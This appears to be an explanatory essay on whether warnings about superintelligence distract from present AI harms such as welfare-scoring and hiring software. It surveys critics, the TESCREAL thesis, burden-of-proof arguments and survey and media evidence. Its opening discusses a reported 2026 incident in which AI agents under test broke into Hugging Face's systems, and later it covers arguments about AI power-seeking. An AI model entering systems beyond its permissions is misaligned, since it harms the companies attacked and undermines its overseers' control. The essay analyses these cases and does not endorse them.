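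The Contrarian's writer calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink", borrowing a term the author Dan Davies uses for an arrangement in which people pass on responsibility until it disappears. The essay's main example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world. The writer thinks OpenAI was presenting the agents as a mysterious creature it had discovered, instead of admitting that it had built a weapon and switched off the safety lock. ITWeb's columnist likewise objects to saying that an AI has "gone rogue", because "people gave the system its permissions, access and operating conditions".

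Both writers are right that somebody chose those conditions. But a company can be fully responsible for a system that surprised it, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite she didn't expect. Investigators may also need to discuss what the agents did, because if two models had the same access and only one attacked another company, the permissions alone would not explain the difference.

Organisations can escape responsibility without any talk of superintelligence. Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions, although they bought its software to help make them, and Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted for years although its software did only arithmetic. Critics therefore need evidence that people blame a company less when they hear that its AI acted on its own, not just examples of failures for which nobody was held responsible. An experimenter could give two groups different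 accounts of the same break-in, one describing "rogue agents" and the other describing a test with weak security, and ask each group what penalty the company deserves.

Investigations can also test whether talk of rogue machines does as much damage as these writers fear. ITWeb's columnist recalls that in 2024 a US review board examined a large breach of a cloud email service, found that the provider could have prevented it, and criticised the company's security culture. The company then promised to put security ahead of new features. Similar findings about specific decisions in incidents with AI agents would suggest that the damage is smaller.

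### Who counts as an expert?

The people who build AI may also gain authority by warning about it. O’Sullivan writes that AI companies have made themselves "humanity’s reluctant guardians", and ITWeb's columnist fears they will become indispensable advisers on how they should be governed. In autumn 2026, Prospect reported Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks journalists believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict disaster, but ignore critics or treat them as the designated sceptics.

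The reaction to Coxon's resignation gives this some support. *Prospect*'s writer found it odd that a junior researcher started such a large debate by repeating years-old warnings, and was dismayed that few reporters asked what he based them on. They seemed to assume that anyone who makes the technology must know best. Yet Coxon and Hinton both left their companies before giving these warnings, so people can also use authority gained in the industry to criticise it. Critics have sometimes had access too, since Crawford and Calo helped organise the White House's workshops.

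Different questions call for different experts. An engineer at an AI company may be the best person to ask whether a model can hack into a bank, but she has no special knowledge of whether a welfare agency should score its claimants. In the Robodebt affair, government lawyers and tribunal members used their knowledge of social security law to recognise the error long before the scheme ended. O'Sullivan similarly argues that citizens in a democracy can debate whether predictive policing should exist without understanding how engineers train a neural network.

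To test whether talk of the singularity has changed who gets heard, a researcher could count who testifies at parliamentary hearings, who sits on advisory bodies and whom newspapers quote. The researcher could then check whether executives gained places while lawyers, social scientists and people harmed by automated decisions lost them. A count would miss influence in private meetings, and it would not show whether a government listened to the critics it invited.

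### Do rules aim at the wrong machines?

Hanna and Bender accused company laboratories of producing research that will "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warning that people who build regulations around "a future fantasy" will give up on governing the technology in front of them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, says that focusing on how to control AI systems that do not yet exist "puts intervention way off on the horizon", while systems that repeat biases or leak private information are already in use.

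Fear of superintelligence could distract legislators from present harms by influencing which systems they regulate. Legislators who fear superintelligence tend to regulate models that took an enormous amount of computing power to train. However strict such a law is, it would not cover a points rule in a welfare office, a small model that ranks job applicants, or Robodebt. The people those systems judge would gain no right to an explanation or an appeal.

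O'Sullivan sees this pattern in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. He says the order mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but placed its strongest duties on the developers of very large models. He also points to the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks, and to the EU's AI Act, though he admits the Act tries to regulate present harms.

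These examples show that governments have paid attention to future systems, but not that any government would otherwise have protected welfare claimants or warehouse workers better. More convincing evidence would be a bill that lost its rules on hiring software during negotiations over extinction risk, or an official's testimony that her department dropped an inquiry into credit scoring to work on superintelligence. A law that covers both present harms and future systems is evidence against displacement, unless legislators weakened one part to get the other.

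### Do companies warn in order to sell?

Many critics suspect that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of its report on the 2023 statement whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and the subheading of Hanna and Bender's essay dismissed such warnings as "glorified press releases". Warning that a product might end civilisation can impress investors, because it implies that the product is very powerful, and it can also make the company look responsible. ITWeb's columnist observes that the industry first asked for money by promising that AI would cure every disease, and now cites the danger as a reason to ask for more. The Contrarian's writer suspects that even a slowdown could help certain companies, by giving them more time to build up profits before they go public.

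Warnings can also cost companies money. A hospital that hears an AI developer say its systems might escape control has a reason to buy something else or wait. A government may respond with rules, inspections or a ban on the most profitable models. The Contrarian essay accepts part of this. It calls it good news that the warnings of 2026 led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation, and mentions a stalled bipartisan bill in Congress and new action by states and cities. Critics can answer that rules may help a large company if its smaller rivals can't afford to comply, but that depends on the rule. A $10 million licence would be a minor expense for a company worth hundreds of billions but could bankrupt a start-up, whereas a limit on the largest models would mainly hurt the leading companies.

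The general charge is hard to refute because it fits nearly anything a company might do. Critics can call a prediction of disaster advertising, silence a way of hiding the danger, faster development greed, and slower development preparation to sell shares. Buolamwini offered a better test when she wrote that companies could prove their fear by not releasing the tools they claim could end humanity. A company would pass if it held back a finished product and lost significant sales as a result, but not if it issued a warning and launched the product the same week.

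ITWeb's columnist cites tobacco and oil companies as precedents, and the evidence against them sets the standard for proving deliberate deception. Internal documents exposed the tobacco industry's efforts to weaken public health measures, and researchers found that a large fossil fuel producer had publicly contradicted its own climate projections. The essays on AI don't offer comparable documents, so O'Sullivan's claim that the distraction is intentional goes beyond his evidence. Even The Contrarian's writer grants that there are "plenty of true believers". Sincere beliefs can still spread because they are profitable, without anyone lying. For example, managers may promote employees whose fears fit the company's plans and lose patience with the rest.

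Some of the people who warn about AI have no product to sell. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a *TIME* article by Brauner and Chan, reports that more than 100 professors of AI joined the public warnings in May 2023, and it urges people to discuss present harms as well. Price and Connelly advise decision makers to disregard attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless those motives affect how credible the advice is. With AI they sometimes do, because the less outsiders can check a company's claims, the more they have to rely on its honesty and the more its financial interests matter. Hanna and Bender complained that nobody could check OpenAI's claims about what GPT-4 had learned to do, because the company would not describe its training data. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of its progress.

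### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the cause in ideas instead of sales. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as a connected bundle:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings;
- extropianism, an optimistic form of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity is coming and people should help to bring it about;
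- cosmism, which looks forward to a transformed humanity spreading through space;
- rationalism, here meaning the community around the forum LessWrong;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a major moral priority.

Gebru and Torres set out the thesis at length in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, they wanted to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI research and what drives people to build it. They trace the values behind that goal to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They also think that people who expect utopia from AGI and people who expect extinction have more in common than either group admits. Both treat AGI as the most important event in history, and both can use it to justify enormous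 projects while neglecting the people whom present systems harm.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and argues that Gebru and Torres treat very different movements as a single one. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although the label groups him with them. Many effective altruists give money to poor people or to campaigns against factory farming, and have no interest in machines that might colonise space.

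Torres has answered that such people don't count as TESCREALists, and denies having said that everyone in the seven movements does. This makes the label more accurate but less informative. If people have to care about AGI or the far future to belong to the bundle, we learn little from finding that its members care about AGI. The label could still be useful if it predicted something else, for example that members oppose laws on hiring software more often than other engineers do. A survey of AI company staff could test this.

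The argument from eugenics has a more general weakness, because the history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to expose racial bias in software. Whether a machine could design a better machine depends on things like the returns to research, not on the politics of the people who first hoped for it. History can still help critics find unexamined assumptions. Eugenicists liked to rank people on a single scale of intelligence, and some of Bostrom's reasoning relies on one too, but the reasons to doubt such a scale don't depend on eugenicists having used it.

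Gebru and Torres also make an engineering criticism that doesn't depend on their genealogy. They call AGI an "unscoped" system, meaning its builders don't specify what it is for, and consider such systems inherently unsafe. Engineers can test a bridge against the loads it has to carry, or a pneumonia model against the patients it will assess, but they can't write a complete list of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. People who fear a superintelligence have much the same worry.

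## Does the distraction argument go through?

The essays that make the distraction argument seldom set out its steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to supply them, drawing on the *Nature* editorial of 2023, a blog post by David Thorstad and press reports of what other critics had said. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

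- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their legislation on possible future systems.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI causes today. It follows logically that the talk does distract from this harm, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise.

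### Testing the four effects

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction was responsible. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and caused the worry. This fits the timing well, though the talk may also have influenced investors. Anthropic, for example, has always presented itself as a safety company, and some of its backers may have liked that. Even then, the extra money would not necessarily distract from present problems, since some of it could pay for work on them.

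Executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Swoboda and colleagues attributed the executives' influence to the power and money they already had. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but companies would do it even without talk of existential risk, and such talk strengthens the case for regulating them. The list of signatures is poor evidence of who has influence, because signing a statement doesn't give anyone access to ministers. The comparison with tobacco is better evidence, because it shows that executives can get a hearing without warning of extinction, though such warnings may still help them.

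There is little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "unacceptable" and the company withdrew the feature. Later that year, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. If the complaint was accurate, OpenAI wanted less discussion of harm in general. These are only two cases, and Google's may be untypical because anyone could see the pictures, so the company had a brand to protect. A rejected job applicant usually can't see what the software did, and her rejection doesn't embarrass the company. Companies might therefore respond quickly to present harms that make headlines and still neglect people affected by automated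 decisions.

On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cited California, where in September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could prove just as disruptive. They also cited the parts of President Biden's executive order that dealt with present harms. The veto shows that the critics' objection can succeed, but it is little evidence of how legislators spend their time, since they had already debated and passed the bill. Laws against deepfakes also do not help people whom a scoring program has turned down.

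Swoboda and colleagues also rejected the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, also notes that warnings about extinction could bring present harms more attention. Both texts cite Erich Grunewald's 2023 review of several indicators, which suggested that present harms had not lost attention. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that some distraction could occur. For example, someone worried about a machine with dangerous goals may see no use in cleaning bias and abusive language out of training data, even if people concerned with present harms consider it a priority.

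### Is the verdict fair?

They concluded that the claims behind the distraction argument were "largely unsupported". That fairly describes the evidence they considered, which ends in 2024, but an unsupported claim may still be true. Attention to present harms could have grown, but more slowly than it would have without talk of extinction.

The reconstruction also makes the argument weaker than it needs to be. It requires all four effects to occur together, but if legislators alone focused on the wrong systems, people would suffer whatever happened to investment. It also omits other ways the distraction could do harm, such as young researchers choosing careers in AI safety over the study of discrimination.

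One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His employer therefore has an interest in the paper's conclusion. The other six are academics, and anyone can check the public evidence the paper cites, so his affiliation is mainly a reason to look for evidence that might be missing from it.

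Thorstad, who wrote *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, defends the distraction argument. In the blog post that Swoboda and colleagues drew on, he says that companies talk about extinction to look safety-minded and escape pressure over the harm they already cause, and that politicians do so to draw attention away from their own failures. He also thinks such talk can worsen present dangers, for instance by encouraging an AI arms race.

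He described another mechanism in an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety. He thinks people concerned with existential risk have captured the term "AI safety", which should also cover problems such as the military use of AI and large-scale theft of information by foreign governments. People who work on those problems then find it harder to get money and attention. Suppose a foundation sets aside $10 million a year for AI safety, and its advisers take this to mean preventing a machine takeover. A group that checks welfare software for errors could not apply, though nobody had decided that its work mattered less. This could happen without any hype or lobbying, so the tests that Swoboda and colleagues ran would not detect it.

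Thorstad's complaint about philanthropy is less relevant to automated decisions. He said that movements such as effective altruism had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from measures that save a life for about $5,000. That money would have come mostly from work like malaria prevention, as in O'Sullivan's similar complaint. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, put total spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $180 million, which makes "billions" look too high for that year. By his count, the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, still gave about twice as much to global health as to AI safety.

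### When is a distraction a mistake?

Whether talk of the singularity distracts from present harms has no bearing on whether the singularity hypothesis is true. The hypothesis depends on whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration, and newspaper coverage doesn't affect that.

A distraction is also bad only if people were using their attention better before. A nurse who leaves a patient with a rash to help one who has stopped breathing is right to neglect the rash.

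For Häggström, a mathematician who says he leans to the AI safety side, a core issue is therefore whether existential risk from AI is real. If it is a "ghost story", as the critic Meredith Whittaker called it, the money should go elsewhere, but if it is real, silencing the people who work on it would be a serious mistake. This choice is too simple, because people also have to decide how much attention each problem gets. A real risk can receive too much money if further research would achieve little, and an improbable one can deserve a few cheap precautions. It is useful to compare what the next million dollars, or the next hour of a parliamentary committee's time, would achieve on each problem.

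Häggström noticed that nearly all the demands for the other side to be quiet come from people who study present harms. They may be less tolerant, or they may be the ones losing out on attention, since people who already have plenty don't need to complain.

His own case for the risk resembles Bostrom's. It includes the claim that a superintelligence may put its own goals above human welfare unless engineers are careful about the goals they give it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a common argument for that claim, one based on the idea that power helps with almost any goal.

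Thorstad points out that this idea alone does not make a machine dangerous. The machine must also be likely to seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money for many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine might likewise have some use for world domination but reject it because of other things it values. He accepts that developers will give machines slightly wrong goals, but argues that such errors need not be dangerous, as with a machine that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea.

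People who believe in the danger reply that small errors in a goal can have terrible results. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It refused to give people tumours on the grounds that doing so would create unnecessary harm. The model could therefore recognise an unstated limit on its instructions, but this is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do, because a model can describe the right choice in conversation and make a different one while carrying out a task.

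Thorstad claims that the leading arguments that machines will seek catastrophic power have gaps, and that the "unprecedented level of international concern" about existential risk needs a correspondingly strong argument. He doesn't claim to have shown that machines won't seek such power.

### How strong must the evidence be?

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, starts from the principle that worse dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities. He and Connelly used it against the *Nature* editorial, and it seems to count against the distraction argument. Here he extends it to the burden of proof. Courts place the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly ignoring an existential risk would be worse still, so Price thinks people who want to set it aside must meet an exceedingly high standard.

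His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had failed after a cold night. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had foreseen this and argued for hours against launching, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

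Price admits that the Thiokol engineers had designed the part they warned about, whereas nobody has yet built the machines that worry AI researchers. Heeding the warning would also have been easier for NASA, which could have waited for a warmer day.

The usual objection to his principle is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises him a vast reward tomorrow. The man hardly believes him, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. In the same way, a tiny probability of a huge enough loss could justify almost anything.

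The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a regulator has time either to fix a hospital program that will otherwise certainly kill 100 people, or to eliminate one of the following risks.

| Probability of disaster | Lives at stake | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 8 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 |
| 1 in a trillion | 8 billion | 0.008 |
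| 1 in a trillion | 10²⁰, including future people | 100 million |

If the regulator looked only at expected deaths, she would fix the hospital program in the third case and leave it alone in the other three. In the fourth case, somebody has turned a negligible risk into an overwhelming one by counting people who might live in the distant future, and could do the same for any other far-fetched disaster.

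Thorstad explained on the podcast that philosophers call this result fanaticism, and that it is hard to avoid. One remedy is to limit how good any outcome can be, but that has an odd consequence. If ten billion people living today made the world half as good as it could ever be, adding any number of happy people could never be worth more than the first ten billion. Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but a million separate one-in-a-million risks together make at least one disaster likely. Thorstad is unsure whether to reject fanaticism, so he does not base his own case on rejecting it.

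Price calls the objection reasonable but irrelevant to AI, because experts give probabilities that are very far from tiny. This answers anyone who accepts those probabilities. But they are personal judgements, which can't distinguish a risk of one in ten million, Price's very crude limit for acceptable risk, from a risk of one in ten thousand. A sceptic who thought the chance of extinction was almost zero could hardly prove that it was below that limit, so in practice Price's principle would stop nearly anyone from dismissing the risk.

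How much to spend on a risk depends on how much the spending would reduce it, not on the size of the risk. At Thorstad's figure of $5,000 to save a life, the $180 million that Haimes counted could have saved 36,000 people. To save as many people now alive, AI safety work would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 220,000. People who believe in the danger may think that is easy to achieve, but nobody can measure such a small change. If the work achieved nothing, 36,000 people would have died whom the money could have saved.

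Price and Thorstad may disagree less than their principles suggest. A low standard of evidence is appropriate for cheap measures, such as paying a few hundred people to study the risk or requiring companies to report incidents. Measures that take large sums from other causes or reshape an industry need a stronger argument, because they can do serious harm if the worry is mistaken. They might, for example, leave a few companies in control of an important technology, whereas a false alarm in an emergency room usually leads to only one unnecessary test.

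### One problem or two?

The contrast between hypothetical and present harms weakened in 2026, when AI agents entered real computer systems without permission. Several writers had already proposed addressing both kinds of harm together.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Price quotes, argued in 2019 that technology can be strongly path-dependent, meaning that decisions made now limit later ones. For instance, a legislature could give inspectors the right to examine software that scores welfare claimants. It would then have trained inspectors and a body of case law by the time much more capable systems arrived. If it instead let vendors treat their models as trade secrets, that right might be much harder to establish later.

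In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher wrote about the battle between short-term and long-term concerns and recommended assessing particular risks separately from the politics of risk. People could then agree that a hiring tool was biased, or that a model could help make a pathogen, without first agreeing about one another's motives. This would improve the debate, but a government with a limited budget would still have to decide what to do first.

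Two philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argued in The Boston Globe in 2023 that present and future harms have the same cause: companies have an incentive to develop AI for their own benefit and release it before making sure it is safe and unbiased. They also warned against using talk of larger risks to divert attention from present ones, although their centre had just organised the statement on extinction. But harms with the same cause may need different remedies. A law that made companies liable for damage could help with both biased software and AI that escapes human control, but an audit that compares a hiring tool's acceptance rates for men and women would not show whether a model can hack into a bank.

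AlgorithmWatch, which works on immediate problems, reaches a similar position from the other side of the debate in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to giving superintelligence outsized attention when highly capable models already need urgent regulation.

A bolder proposal is to reduce ordinary human failings, such as carelessness, malice and gullibility about hype, and expect that to prevent extinction as well. Swoboda and colleagues examined this as a separate argument and were not convinced. Researchers unaware of one another might each publish a harmless result, and the results might be dangerous in combination. A defender could call this lack of coordination a human failing too, but then every technological disaster would count as one, and the proposal would give no practical guidance. Regulators might also have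 to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two concerns more closely. She distinguishes decisive existential risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative existential risk, in which smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in the news, false accusations might destroy trust in public agencies, and repeated attacks on software might leave power and payment systems fragile.

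Moderate harms could combine into a much larger danger. Suppose a society has five independent safeguards, such as its courts and its press, and a crisis becomes irreversible only if all five fail. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, all five fail in one crisis in 100,000. If AI doubles each chance to 20 percent, all five fail in about one crisis in 3,100, which is 32 times as often.

If Kasirzadeh is right, concentrating on a sudden takeover could distract people from another route to catastrophe, and someone who considers an intelligence explosion impossible would still have reason to worry. But it is difficult to show that the damage would be irreversible. Australians eventually stopped Robodebt, though it took years, and the government repaid much of the money. An accumulative catastrophe requires harm to build up faster than people can repair it, which is hard to measure. The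 idea also gives little help with setting priorities, since almost any harm might contribute to a collapse. A person who receives a false debt notice deserves a remedy whether or not her case makes society more fragile.

### Where the two concerns conflict

Some measures against catastrophe could make present problems worse, even if people are willing to consider both. A government might forbid companies to train the largest models without a licence. If it licensed only three, inspectors could follow every large project and stop a dangerous one, whereas they would probably miss some projects if there were 300 developers. But the three companies could also raise prices, impose terms on the businesses and public agencies that needed their models, and lobby together. Regulators could limit the prices, but customers would still have only three suppliers to choose from.

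Publishing a model's weights raises a similar problem. Independent researchers can then test the model for bias without asking its developer, and small firms can run it on their own computers. But nobody can recall the weights if someone later finds that the model helps people make biological weapons. The developer could instead give approved auditors private access, which would let researchers test for bias but wouldn't let small firms run the model themselves.

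Privacy can conflict with preventing misuse. A company that stores and scans its users' conversations might catch someone planning an attack, but it would also hold a record of what all its other users asked about their illnesses, debts and employers.

Even when two measures are compatible, they may compete for money. Suppose an agency has $2 million a year for audits. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon costs $400,000, because it requires rare specialists, while auditing a hiring tool costs $50,000. Each weapons test then replaces eight hiring audits. If the law required only that the agency test AI for "safety", officials who understood the word in the narrow sense Thorstad complains of could spend the whole budget on five weapons tests. Legislators could prevent this by requiring both kinds of test and funding them separately, though they would still have to decide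 how to divide the money.

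## Has attention to the singularity displaced attention to present harms?

The best evidence is on public opinion, where warnings about superintelligence seem to leave concern about present harms largely intact. Counts of news stories, research papers and grants show no clear displacement, though few of these counts could have detected it. The British government and the European Union have each made biased software a lower priority or allowed more time to deal with it, but lobbying, economic competition and unfinished technical standards could explain those decisions without any influence from predictions of a singularity.

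### What the public worries about

The most direct evidence comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines, which were real, in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

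Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose which ones to test after seeing the results.

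The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, with the adjusted P value in brackets. A dash marks a rating that the article doesn't report for that study.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
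|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

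Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that clearly passes the threshold. The exception is the result that critics would have predicted. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points out of ten lower, perhaps because almost anything looks small beside extinction. The adjusted P value of 0.051 misses the threshold too narrowly to be a good reason to ignore the result. However, Study 3 did not repeat it, although it had more participants and asked each of them to rate every harm instead of one. The effects compatible with Study 3, calculated from its unadjusted P value of 0.45, range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The title's "do not distract" is a little stronger than this, and in the text Hoes and Gilardi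 more carefully report no consistent evidence of distraction.

Every group in Study 3, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took "extinction" literally, so the ten-point impact scale probably measures something vaguer than the number of deaths.

Ratings also don't require a trade-off the way attention does. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but she can't spend the same evening at two public meetings. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank harms and to sign a petition, but their article uses only the three ratings to test the distraction hypothesis.

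Participants in the experiments also saw only five headlines in 2024, far less exposure than months of news, and they were ordinary people rather than editors, funders or legislators. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

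Narayanan, the Princeton researcher who became disillusioned with work on algorithmic fairness, praised the paper and admitted he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was wrong about policy as well as individual opinion, because people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

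Campaigners have found that warning of extinction is a poor way to rouse people. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last.

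In this kind of test, one theme can rise only if another falls, so the test can't show whether a warning about extinction makes people care less about other issues. It does show which theme wins when themes compete, and extinction did not win. But messages about inequality also did badly, and inequality is closer than children's safety to the harm done by a biased hiring program. Critics who want more attention for welfare claimants may therefore face stronger competition from concerns about jobs and children's safety than from the singularity.

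The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI risk, including the risk of extinction. They recommend talking about jobs and relationships to build support for regulation. If campaigners take that advice, they will spend some of their effort to prevent a catastrophe on publicising harms that people already experience.

### What newspapers print

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described a negative effect of AI. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the open letters of 2023. An article could count towards more than one category.

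| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6 percent |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9 percent |
| – of which privacy | 13.6 percent |
| – of which discrimination and bias | 13.0 percent |
| Existential risks | 7.2 percent |
| Environmental risks | 1.9 percent |

About 2,120 articles were on discrimination and 1,180 on existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8 percent.

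These figures are rough. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the articles, and about 15 percent of the 1,060 decisions they checked were plainly wrong. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from reading about three-quarters of the articles they had selected, so subscription newspapers are probably under-represented. But existential risk would have to be several times more common than they measured to dominate the coverage.

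Stories about extinction could have displaced stories about discrimination even if they made up a small share of coverage. An average over nearly three years doesn't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer when stories about extinction became more common. It also counts a front-page story the same as a paragraph on page 20. If the stories about extinction ran on front pages, readers may have seen far more of them than the count suggests.

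Journalists seem to prefer harm that has already happened. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that misinformation and deliberate misuse of AI are more prominent in the news than in academic papers on AI risk. Reporters can interview the victim of a false arrest or a deepfake, but for a story about superintelligence they usually have only experts who disagree.

Google searches and Twitter follower counts give a rough idea of public interest. In his 2023 review of the evidence, Erich Grunewald found that searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after that spring's warnings about extinction from AI than before. Well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and some gained a large number at about the time of the warnings.

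Grunewald also used a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. A rise in searches about existential risk was associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against biased software. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. He conceded that the model surely left something out. He also works in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about extinction. ChatGPT had just made AI a common topic of conversation, which could have raised interest in every kind of harm and hidden a small loss of attention to present harms.

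### Where researchers and money go

If concern about the singularity had drawn researchers away from present harms, work on AI ethics should have shrunk or at least fallen behind work on AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found 2,874 papers on AI safety, 2,959 on AI ethics and 609 on both in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Together these made up only about 6 percent of the 102,329 papers at those conferences, so either field could have grown a great deal by attracting people from the rest of AI research, without taking anyone from the other.

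The safety papers cover more than superintelligence. Roytburg and Miller identified them by keywords and counted technical problems, such as making a model robust when conditions change, as safety. Research on the singularity in the strict sense would be a smaller group, so the near-equal totals are a poor guide to how much of it there is.

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied whether the two fields work together, and concluded that they rarely do. About 83 percent of the co-authorship links in their network joined researchers of the same type. One percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. Most of that concentration comes from the way co-authorship works in general, since the figure was still 53 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had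 a record that mixed safety and ethics, so the gap may be narrower than the paper's title implies.

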